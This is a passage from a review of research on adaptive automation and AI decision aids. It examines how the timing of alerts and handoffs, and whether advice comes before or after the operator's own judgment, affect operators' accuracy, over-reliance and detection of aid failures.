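| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 78.6 |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 67.3 |

With the arrows, students who had been away decided as accurately as those who had watched the readings without a break. The arrows also cut their response time from 26.4 seconds to 23.9, still much slower than the 14.6 seconds that uninterrupted students took without arrows. The arrows showed what had changed, but students still had to remember what they had been doing.

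Students who had not been interrupted did no better with the arrows. Their correct decisions fell from 80% to 70%, but the drop was not statistically reliable, and each student made only three decisions per condition. Some complained that the arrows distracted them and gave them more to look at. Van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that support raised workload in this condition, but the increase was only 3.1 points on a 150-point scale, and they report no separate test of it. There is stronger evidence that the value of the arrows depended on whether the student had been interrupted.

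This suggests that an adaptive aid could be triggered by an operator's return from another screen, which a computer can detect more easily than it can infer her workload from her pulse. The aid could show her what had changed and remove the arrows once she had caught up. It would have to keep recording changes while she was away, so only the display would be adaptive. Van der Kleij and colleagues did not test such an aid, and their arrows were accurate, so the experiment does not show whether returning operators would notice that an arrow was missing.

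In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) varied when a language model offered help but kept the kind of help the same. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge while sensors measured their skin conductance and software tracked hesitations in their mouse movements. The system offered help when either measure suggested overload. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question for the model to explain.

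The system adjusted its threshold after every question. In the well-timed condition, a wrong answer without help made the next offer more likely, while a right answer after the participant had declined help made it less likely. The mistimed condition reversed these rules, and a third condition changed the threshold at random. Participants answered 62% of questions correctly when help was well timed, 51% when it was mistimed and 55% when the adjustments were random.

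Participants also accepted more help in the well-timed condition, on an average of 9.8 of the 20 questions, compared with 6.0 in the mistimed condition and 6.8 in the random one. Compared with the mistimed condition, they had help on 3.7 more questions and got about two more right. The extra help alone would account for that difference if each explanation raised the chance of a correct answer by a little over 50 percentage points. That would be a large effect for a short explanation, so timing may have contributed as well. Good timing may also be why people accepted more help. But Liu and colleagues had no always-on condition, and an aid that offered help on all 20 questions might have done just as well.

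The mistimed condition was also easy to beat. Under its reversed rules, someone who got a question wrong without help became less likely to be offered help on the next one, so the system's mistakes could build on each other. Even in the well-timed condition, only 61% of the system's judgments about whether participants felt they needed help were right. The system also adjusted its threshold using the correct answers, which would rarely be available in a control room.

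Liu and colleagues measured whether people answered correctly, not whether they noticed errors in the model's explanations. Better timing might make such errors more harmful, because people accept more of the help and may rely more on advice they rarely see.

### Who should do the switching

With an adaptable aid, the operator decides when to switch it on, so the system doesn't need sensors to estimate her workload. But de Greef and Arciszewski point out that an operator who is already overloaded would probably neglect the extra task of asking for help. A supervisor could switch the aid on for her, but would probably need an independent measure of her workload.

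Bailey and colleagues compared automatic and manual switching in two experiments funded by NASA. Each experiment began with 40 students, of whom 36 completed the tasks well enough for analysis. They tracked a target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level and watched four gauges. An automated system corrected the gauges when they drifted, but it failed in either 10% or 35% of cases, and the students had to catch these failures. The gauge system stayed on throughout, and only the joystick task switched between manual and automatic.

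In one experiment, brain activity controlled the switching. Electrodes on the scalp measured fast beta waves, which increase with alertness, and slower alpha and theta waves. The computer combined them into an engagement index:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

In the brain-controlled group, the joystick task became automatic when a student's engagement rose above its usual level and manual when it fell below. Each student in a comparison group received the switching schedule of someone in the brain-controlled group, regardless of their own brain activity. Both groups therefore had the same amount and pattern of help, and differed only in whether its timing matched the student's own state. Parasuraman and colleagues' reconnaissance experiment had no such control.

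The students whose own brain activity controlled the switching detected 87% of the gauge failures, and the comparison group detected 77%, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Tracking, fuel management and workload ratings did not differ reliably either. With 18 students in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

The brain-controlled switching appeared to improve situation awareness among students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. This was one result among many tests, so it needs to be replicated. The joystick task stayed automatic for an average of only about ten seconds at a time, and Bailey and colleagues thought students may have found the frequent changes hard to manage.

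In the other experiment, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. A comparison group again received the same schedules but could not control them. The students who controlled the switching rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 in the comparison group, and their error score for fuel management was 43% higher. Both groups had the same help, so the extra work probably came from deciding when to ask for it. The students who asked most often also tracked worst, although they may have asked more often because they were struggling.

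Most of these students used the automatic mode only about 7% of the time, despite their high workload. They detected 89% of the gauge failures and the comparison group detected 82%, again not a reliable difference. The gauge system's failure rate had a clearer effect than who controlled the switching. Students caught 91% of failures when the system failed often but only 80% when it failed rarely.

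Bailey and colleagues also compared the brain-controlled group with the students who pressed the space bar. The brain-controlled group rated their workload lower (58.6 against 73.5) but did not perform reliably better on any task. This comparison is weaker than the ones within each experiment because the groups came from separate experiments and had different amounts of help. Brain signals might also help decide when to sound an alarm, but a 2022 study of EEG and hazard alerts did not test a working adaptive alarm.

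The system can also detect the need for help and let the operator decide whether to accept it. Vogl and colleagues tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who each did four sessions of simulated flight tasks. A workload model determined when the system should take over a task. In some sessions the aviators could choose whether to hand over the task, and in others the system forced the handoff. The researchers also varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why.

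Voluntary handoffs increased trust in the automation and helped the aviators maintain their understanding of the situation as tasks were transferred. The effect on understanding was large (η² = 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1). Contrary to what Vogl and colleagues had expected, the explanatory displays raised workload. They also made the aviators worse at monitoring the system and handling several tasks at once. Voluntary handoffs with displays that gave no explanation produced the best overall results.

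The voluntary handoffs may have avoided much of the burden that Bailey's students faced, because the aviators only had to respond when the system flagged a need for help, rather than keep judging this themselves. But the system was adaptive in all four sessions, so the experiment does not show whether voluntary switching is better than an aid that stays on.

Trust is also an ambiguous measure of success here. With voluntary handoffs, the aviators spent less time checking tasks that the system had taken over, which Vogl and colleagues regard as a reduction in excessive monitoring. This is an improvement if the automation is working, since it frees attention for other tasks, but it could be complacency if the automation is about to fail. Researchers cannot tell which it is from eye movements and trust ratings without also counting the failures that the aviators missed.

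Asking for consent also takes time, and an overloaded operator may ignore the request. For urgent events, a designer could use the arrangement in de Greef and Arciszewski's naval system, where the computer acts and informs the crew, who can stop it. An operator who is too busy to respond then still gets help, but she has little chance of stopping the computer when it is wrong.

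## How early an alert should arrive when the operator is busy

An accurate aid that is on at the right moment can still fail if its alert leaves the operator too little time. Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan link these incidents to the system's automatic mode, in which the computer decided to fire and the crew had about 15 seconds to veto the decision. Cummings and colleagues judged this too short to rule out the false targets that the radar was known to produce, or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

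Warning people earlier seems the obvious answer, but a busy operator can put off an early alert and then forget it. She acts in time only if

time to notice the alert + time spent on other work first + time to respond ≤ lead time.

Suppose a drone operator has three 8-second tasks waiting when an alert warns that a drone is heading into a storm. Rerouting the drone takes 6 seconds. If she notices the alert at once but deals with it last, she finishes after 3 × 8 + 6 = 30 seconds. If the alert arrives 41 seconds before the drone reaches the storm, she has 11 seconds to spare, but if it arrives only 27 seconds before, she is 3 seconds too late unless she reroutes the drone first.

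The longer lead time lets her keep working in the order she planned, but she has to remember the storm while she does it. To avoid damage to the drone, she has to start rerouting it within 35 seconds of the alert. If two more 8-second tasks come in and she does those first, she won't start until 40 seconds after the alert, and the drone will be damaged despite the early warning.

### A cue timed by eye movements

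*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) compared alerts with roughly these two lead times. Students supervised five drones that flew in straight lines across a map toward targets. When a drone arrived, the student opened a photograph and searched it for an object such as a ship. During the search, the other drones kept flying but the student could not give them commands. The map also contained 18 hazards that damaged any drone crossing them. To prevent this, students could give the drone a new target or plot a route around the hazard.

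The aid made a hazard flash blue when it threatened a drone. For some students, the flashing began as soon as the drone's path met the hazard, on average 40.9 seconds before the drone would reach it. For others, it began only when a model predicted that the student would not react in time, which left an average of 26.8 seconds.

The model grew out of fan-out, a formula that Crandall and colleagues proposed in 2005 for the largest number of vehicles one person can control. In its simplest form,

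fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can be left alone before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others in the meantime. The fan-out, or the number of vehicles one operator can handle, is therefore 60/15 + 1 = 5. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell added to the interaction time the time a vehicle spends waiting because the operator is busy with other vehicles or has not noticed that it needs attention. If each interaction involves 5 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4.

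Fan-out gives a single limit for a whole job. The eye-movement model uses similar quantities to predict, every half second, whether a particular operator will fail to deal with a particular hazard. It has three inputs:

- how long the drone will take to reach the hazard, counted from when its path first crossed it (in place of neglect time)
- how long the operator took to look at the objects involved (in place of the wait to be noticed)
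- how many times her eyes rested on irrelevant objects (in place of the wait in the queue)

A model calculates the probability of damage, and the hazard flashes when that probability passes a threshold. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, found that cues timed this way halved the rate of damage compared with no cues.

The model is based only on where the operator has looked. Some students in Manzey's life-support simulation looked at a reading without taking it in. If an operator did the same with a hazard, the model would treat her as attentive, and her cue might come late or not at all.

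### Warnings put off and warnings missed

Gartenberg and colleagues compared early and late cues using data from 45 students, who each did two ten-minute sessions. Their main measure was overall performance, defined as the number of times a drone took damage.

| Measure | Early cue | Late cue |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 40.9 s | 26.8 s |
| Damage incidents | 2.70 | 3.77 |
| Threats that students looked at after the cue | 90% | 85% |
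| Time from looking at the cue to acting | 7.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Times a student looked at a threat, then turned to other work | 12.2 | 5.3 |

The difference in damage was not statistically reliable, but the groups were too small to show that the cues were equally good. The results are compatible with anything from about one fewer incident with the late cue to about three more.

The students were more than twice as likely to look at a threat and then do something else before acting on it with the early cue than with the late cue. With the late cue, they also acted sooner once they had looked. Gartenberg and colleagues expected these differences to lead to different kinds of failure, and sorted the incidents into three types. In a noticing error, the student never looked at the threat. In a time-out error, the student looked too late to act. In a delay error, the student looked in time, turned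 to something else and did not come back soon enough.

Delay errors made up a larger share of the failures with the early cue than with the late one. Noticing errors made up a larger share with the late cue, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Time-out errors were about equally common with both. The analysis covered only the 35 or so students who made errors. Most of them probably made only a few, so one error could change a student's percentages a lot.

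Gartenberg and colleagues attribute delay errors to forgetting and poor planning. But the students may also have had a good reason to wait, because one of the 18 hazards jumped to a new place every four seconds. If each hazard was equally likely to be the next to move, one that flashed 41 seconds before the drone was due to reach it had about a 44% chance of moving first, and one that flashed 27 seconds before had about a 32% chance. Waiting to act on an early cue was therefore often harmless, and sometimes it spared the student an unnecessary reroute.

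The experiment had no group without cues, so it can't show how much damage either cue prevented. The halving that Breslow and colleagues found provides an estimate for the late cue only.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested the effect of wrong cues. For some of the 22 students, the model still set the timing of the cue, but a random hazard flashed instead of the threatening one. These students looked at 25% of the flashes, while students with accurate cues looked at 61%. They seem to have learned to ignore the cue, as people often do after many false alarms. They also had about twice as many damage incidents (3.95 against 1.86).

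This comparison comes closer to measuring how well people detect an aid's errors, since nearly every wrong flash also left a real threat unmarked. Students with the random cue still looked at 83% of the real threats and resolved 87% of those, compared with 89% and 97% with the accurate cue. Multiplying these averages suggests that students left about 28% of threats unresolved with the random cue and 14% with the accurate one, which matches the doubling of damage. Again, without a no-cue group, it is unclear whether the random flashes did harm or gave no help.

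The doubling is less certain than it looks. Students in the second experiment with the same accurate, model-timed cue averaged 3.77 damage incidents, almost as many as those with random flashes in the first. Both experiments used the same simulation and drew undergraduates from the same university, so differences between small groups of students can evidently be as large as the apparent effect of making the cue accurate.

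### Collision warnings for drivers

The evidence for early alerts is stronger in driving, where lead times are only a few seconds. In *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002) tested 120 drivers in a realistic simulator. Occasionally, a voice asked the driver to press a button near the rearview mirror and count how often the digit 4 appeared on a display there. Twice, pressing the button also made the car in front brake hard.

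The warning system calculated when a driver needed a warning in order to stop two meters short of the car in front, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The early version also assumed fairly gentle braking, at 0.40 g, so it sounded about 0.15 seconds after the car in front began to brake. The late version assumed hard braking, at 0.75 g, and sounded after about 1.34 seconds.

Drivers crashed in 45.5% of these emergencies when they had no warning, 22.5% when the warning was late and 8.8% when it was early. In *Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior*, McGehee, Brown and colleagues also found fewer and milder crashes with an early warning when the car ahead was stationary.

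As with the drone cues, people reacted faster to the later alert. Drivers lifted their foot from the accelerator 0.76 seconds after the late warning, compared with 1.14 seconds after the early one. Lee and colleagues suggest that some drivers had already begun to recognize the danger before the late warning sounded. But the late warning came 1.2 seconds after the early one, so the faster reaction recovered only about a third of the lost time. Neither warning made drivers brake harder, and they braked at just under 0.6 g on average, less than the rate assumed in the late version.

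Drivers had little chance to make a delay error, because they faced only one danger and the response was to brake. Gartenberg and colleagues also think their findings may apply only where several events compete for attention. An early alert therefore seems safest when the operator can respond immediately and has nothing more urgent to do.

The crash figures don't reflect the main drawback of warning early, because the drivers received only three warnings in about half an hour, all correct. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that on real roads, an earlier alert is more likely to prove unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the danger passes by itself. Drivers who get many unnecessary alerts trust the system less.

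A car could reduce this drawback by giving early warnings only to drivers who are looking away. Smith, Bakowski and Witt (2008), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology*, tested parts of this idea in a simulator with 150 employees of a car-parts company. Each condition had ten people, and each person faced only one emergency, since people react faster once they have been surprised. Distracted drivers who got a warning half a second after the car in front braked began braking at 2.26 seconds, while those warned a second later began at 3.11 seconds. None of the nine drivers analyzed in the early group crashed, compared with two of the ten in the later group, but the groups were too small to establish a difference in crashes.

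Drivers who were already watching the road gained little from any warning, so Smith and colleagues concluded that turning off these drivers' alerts, or only the sound, was unlikely to make them less safe. However, in an additional experiment with 20 people, Lee and colleagues found that warnings helped even undistracted drivers. Both results come from small groups, and where a driver is looking doesn't always show whether he is paying attention. Smith and colleagues note that in a study of 100 cars on real roads, two of 15 rear-end crashes happened just after the driver seemed to be daydreaming. So they thought it might be safer to soften or delay an attentive driver's collision warning than to suppress it.

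### Holding an alert until a break

An alert can also cause errors in the work it interrupts. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes an airline crew in Detroit who were going through their preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxiing instructions. The crew never resumed the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

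If there is enough lead time, the aid can hold an alert until a natural break in the operator's work. Iqbal (2010), in *Oasis*, defines a breakpoint as the boundary between two units of an activity, which can range from single steps to whole tasks. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, found that people reacted faster and felt less frustrated when notifications came at breakpoints than when they came immediately. Iqbal also cites evidence that people return to the interrupted task more quickly after notifications at breakpoints. These studies concerned ordinary computer work, where a short delay does much less harm than it would in a control room.

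McFarlane tested the timing of interruptions in a task that could not be paused. He had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building. Each character had to bounce three times, in three different places, to be saved. Eighty times in each four-and-a-half-minute trial, a problem came up that required matching shapes or colors and hid the game, which kept running. The problems appeared in one of four ways:

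- immediately
- when the player chose, after a brief flash had announced them
- when few characters were in the air, as an estimate of low workload
- on a fixed schedule, every 25 seconds

Letting players choose gave the best overall performance. The only advantage of interrupting them immediately was that they finished the matching problems slightly sooner. Holding problems back until the estimated workload was low did not reliably save more characters than interrupting immediately. This may be partly because the estimate included the number of characters in the air but not how soon the next one would land.

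The players' choice therefore had the same drawback as the early drone cue, because it let them put the interruption off. A late answer did little harm in the game, but an aid giving a safety alert would need a limit on how long it could wait for a break. If the drone operator needs 4 seconds to notice an alert and 6 to respond, an aid that detects the storm 41 seconds ahead can hold the alert for at most 31 seconds, or 17 if it detects the storm only 27 seconds ahead. Waiting the full time would leave her no margin if she was in the middle of another task.

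Delaying alerts may also lead an operator to take silence as a sign that all is well when the aid has already detected a problem and is holding the alert until she finishes typing. A brief signal like the flash in McFarlane's game avoids this by showing her at once that an alert is waiting.

### Two alerts for one problem

Early cues seem to fail because of delay, and late ones because operators don't notice them, so Gartenberg and colleagues propose using both. The first would tell the operator about the problem while she still has time to plan, and the second would remind her when it becomes urgent. *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) applies a similar idea to people who forget the last step of a task, such as taking the original document out of a photocopier.

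The closest tests of two-stage alerts come from driving. *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004) had drivers use an in-car email system while a collision warning system monitored the car ahead. Some drivers received graded alerts, which grew stronger as the danger increased, and others received a single alarm. The graded alerts gave drivers a larger safety margin and led to fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings, and in a second experiment drivers trusted them more. *Driver Preference of Collision Warning Strategy and Modality* (Hoffman, Lee and Hayes) found signs that drivers also preferred a seat that vibrated in stages to one that vibrated only when a collision was imminent.

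An earlier experiment that Smith and colleagues describe was less favorable. It had 24 drivers, half of them distracted by a task that took their eyes off the road. One version of the warning system added a spoken caution, such as "lead vehicle braking", before the main alarm, and another gave the main alarm earlier. The earlier alarm did more than the spoken caution to speed up distracted drivers' responses to hard braking. Those drivers nevertheless rated the version with the spoken caution the most useful, the most trusted and the most annoying. Their preference is therefore weak evidence that it protected them better.

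For the drone operator, the first alert could come 41 seconds ahead and the second 27 seconds ahead, but only if she had not yet changed the drone's route. Because the second alert would depend on her actions rather than her gaze, it would also come if she had looked at the storm without taking it in. If it arrives just as she starts an 8-second task that she cannot interrupt, she needs 8 seconds to finish the task, 4 to notice the alert and 6 to reroute the drone. That takes 18 seconds in total and leaves 9 to spare. A second alert only 15 seconds ahead would come too late.

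An operator who missed the first alert would probably be more likely to miss the second, because the workload that made her miss the first would often still be there 14 seconds later. If she missed each alert in one case out of ten, she would miss both in one case in 100 if the misses were unrelated, but the true figure would probably be higher.

She might also come to depend on the second alert as a reminder. If she expects it every time, she has less reason to remember the first alert or check on the drone herself, and if it fails, she may think the danger has passed. To test for this, researchers would have to leave out the second alert in some cases and count how often operators still acted on the first, compared with operators who had only ever had one alert. Comparing crashes or damage would not reveal the problem if the alerts always worked.

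## Advice before or after the operator's own judgment

A decision aid can show its advice as soon as the operator has a case in front of her, or wait until she has formed her own view. Suppose software has classified a recording of a patient's heart as normal. If the physician sees that result before she plays the recording, she listens expecting a healthy heart. If she sees it only after giving her own answer, she listens without that expectation and can then compare her answer with the software's.

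In theory, whether advice comes before or after the operator's own judgment should make no difference. An inspector of metal castings has the same X-ray image and the same answer from the software either way, so if she weighs them correctly she reaches the same decision. Any effect of the order must come from how people gather evidence or how they weigh it.

### How the order could matter

Advice that comes first can act as an anchor, pulling the final judgment toward it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) describe the usual explanation in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. People adjust away from the anchor, but adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too soon, especially when they are in a hurry. Advice can also narrow the search. A physician who expects a normal heart may stop listening after a few beats, while one who expects a murmur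 may concentrate on the part of the heartbeat where murmurs occur and miss something else.

An operator who judges first has an independent answer to compare with the aid's. Working alone, the casting inspector is right about 84% of the time and her software 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 227 of every 1,000 castings. The software is wrong on 84 of those and she is wrong on 143. Judging first therefore exposes 84 of the software's 100 mistakes as disagreements, which she can recheck. It doesn't expose the other 16, because she has made the same mistake and the software's answer seems to confirm hers.

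Giving advice after the operator's own judgment takes more time, because she has to work through every case before she gets any help. She may also give the advice too little weight after doing the work herself. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favor of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that match what they already think.

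Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how firmly people hold on to a first answer. They had 27 people solve visual pattern puzzles alone, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, still far below the AI's past accuracy, which was displayed as about 76%. The AI's explanation, shown last, made participants more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). The odds that participants would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale.

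These participants rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average, although barely more than a third of their answers were right, so their confidence was a poor reason to keep those answers. In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people saw the AI's answer together with the puzzle. The AI was right 60% of the time, and the average accuracy of the four groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, about what they would have achieved by copying it. They correctly solved only 16–38% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong. The comparison is rough because the people and puzzles differed between the experiments, but it fits the idea that judging first leads people to use advice less, whether the advice is good or bad.

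### Cognitive forcing

Asking operators for their own judgment first is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, habitual reasoning at the moment of decision so that people have to think the case through. AI researchers took the idea from medicine, where checklists, diagnostic time-outs and instructions to rule out an alternative serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. One group had no help. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, in one case with a note when the AI was uncertain. The remaining three groups each had a different form of cognitive forcing:

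- participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer
- participants waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image
- participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better without help. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than people who don't, so the operators least inclined to check the advice would get the least protection.

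Of the three designs, only the requirement to answer first guarantees that the operator commits herself before she sees the advice, although she can still enter any answer just to get to the AI's. The 30-second delay gives her time to think, but she may not use it. Advice on request amounts to an adaptable aid for each case. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them, and that letting them ask for it could avoid this. But an operator who requests advice at the start of every case still sees it before making her own judgment, and one who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to request it.

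### Judging first against the clock

These drawbacks are more serious under high workload. Swaroop and colleagues measured both accuracy and time in two experiments with online participants, who played doctors treating sick aliens. Participants had to work out the best medicine for each alien from a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules. Some had no AI advice, some saw it before answering, some saw it after giving a first answer, and some got a random mix of the three from one puzzle to the next. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that participants followed.

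In the experiment with 159 participants, everyone alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. This made the countdown's effect harder to isolate, because people who had worked with it kept up the faster pace after it was removed. In another experiment, 316 participants therefore each worked through a single 20-minute block, either with or without timers. The timers recommended 60 seconds per puzzle but did not cut anyone off.

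| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers** | | | |
| No advice | 66% | 86 | – |
| Advice before | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice after | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Random mix | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| **Timers** | | | |
| No advice | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice before | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with advice did not differ reliably on any measure. With timers, participants who saw the advice first were about 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who answered first, and they followed more of the bad recommendations. Accuracy was about the same in both groups. Someone who rejects a wrong recommendation can still choose another wrong medicine, so catching more of the aid's errors doesn't necessarily lead to more right answers.

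The better order depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At these average speeds, a participant under time pressure who saw the advice first would complete about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, score the equivalent of about 22 fully correct answers, and follow about seven bad recommendations. A participant who answered first would complete about 22 puzzles, score the equivalent of about 17 fully correct answers, and follow about four bad recommendations. An emergency department with a full waiting room might prefer to show the advice first because it is faster, unless following a bad recommendation could be fatal.

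A deadline can also limit either the time for a first answer or the time to reconsider it after seeing advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others on people who answered before seeing advice. Cutting the time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, while cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect. A rushed operator who has already answered may leave her answer unchanged.

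The best order may also depend on the person. Participants who over-relied on advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Swaroop and colleagues found that, on hard puzzles done under time pressure, over-reliers in the mixed group scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others in that group were slower when they answered first and no more accurate. This exploratory analysis split about 45 people into two groups, so it supports testing such tailoring but not adopting it.

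### Help that appears less often

If constant advice weakens checking, giving it less often may not help, because Noti and Chen found that people rely on advice more when they see it less often. Swaroop and colleagues, who built on that work, call this the scarcity effect. They looked for it in their mixed group, whose members saw the advice first on about a third of the puzzles. Without timers, these participants followed more of the bad advice on those puzzles than people who saw the advice first every time. With timers, there was no reliable difference, perhaps because time pressure had already increased over-reliance.

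Scarcity may not be the explanation. The mixed group had some kind of advice on two-thirds of the puzzles, so advice was not rare, and its format kept changing. Participants who had just worked through a puzzle alone, or had to answer before getting any help, may have welcomed a ready answer on the next one. They may also have guessed that the AI offered advice when it had something useful to offer, although the advice appeared at random. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how often the advice appears without changing its format.

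Even if people trust occasional advice more, withholding it can still reduce the number of errors they follow. Suppose an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and an operator follows 40 of those errors. If the aid gives no advice in a random half of the cases, she sees only about 50 wrong recommendations. She would have to follow more than 80% of them, up from 40%, to follow more errors than before. The larger drawback is that she also loses about 450 correct recommendations and has to handle those cases alone.

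Withholding advice works better when the aid is silent in the cases it is likely to get wrong. If the silent half contained 80 of the 100 errors, only 20 of the 500 recommendations she saw would be wrong, and she would be justified in relying on them more. Noti and Chen did something similar with predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. They showed the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person, and overall performance improved. An adaptive aid that goes silent because the operator is coping well does not become more accurate when it does give advice, so the operator has no reason to trust that advice more.

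The scarcity effect seems to conflict with the 1996 experiment, in which ten minutes of manual control made people better at catching an automated system's failures. Manual control may have helped by restoring the habit of looking at the gauges. Solving a puzzle without advice doesn't restore a habit like that, because participants have to read each new set of rules anyway. So designers who want operators to keep checking have better evidence for scheduling periods of manual work than for giving advice in only some cases.

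### Skin diseases and deference

Two medical studies published in 2026 tested the order of advice, and their results suggest different conclusions. In the larger, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of work that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. Each person saw 12 images. The AI was right on ten of the 12 moles and on about 79% of the physicians' images.

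Participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's in half the conditions and saw the AI's first in the other half. To give everyone two attempts, Xu and colleagues then hid the AI's answer from those who had seen it first and asked them to reconsider. Final accuracy was almost identical in both orders, for the public and for physicians. The second attempt may have weakened any anchoring, since it gave people time to reconsider that a clinic would not normally provide.

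Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who received written explanations from a language model, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. After adjustment for experience and other characteristics, the difference was 12 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Among physicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, the order made no difference to this share. This evidence is weaker than the description in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department at Columbia University, which states that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it".

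The evidence on the public is somewhat stronger. Seeing the AI's advice first raised the share of people who deferred to it by 7 to 10 percentage points with each of the four types of explanation. No single difference was statistically reliable, but four similar results in the same direction are more convincing than one.

This measure of deference works poorly for physicians. Without the AI, their first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still have about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The low starting accuracy also weakens the finding that wrong advice barely reduced physicians' accuracy, because they had little to lose. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, far less often than the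 AI's, so many of them were giving its advice too little weight.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, describes a variation in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This would use the advice to broaden the clinician's search, which a single AI diagnosis tends to end early. The experiment did not test this variation.

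### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging first helps people notice that an aid has broken down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened, while the other half classified the sound first and could then change their answer.

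Average accuracy after advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first made no difference overall, but in the last block participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the advice first. The AI was wrong on every recording in that block and there were only two possible answers, so these percentages are also how often participants rejected its errors.

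The pattern across the four blocks differed reliably between the groups, but the gap in the last block is uncertain because it was little more than one recording per person and scores varied widely. Based on the averages and their spread, the true difference could be anywhere from 27 points in favor of seeing the advice first to about two points in favor of judging first. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

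The participants who judged first could still hear the difference. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so in the later blocks they were changing right answers to wrong ones. Yet their confidence in those unaided answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to mistakenly doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and only 18 reported one when asked directly.

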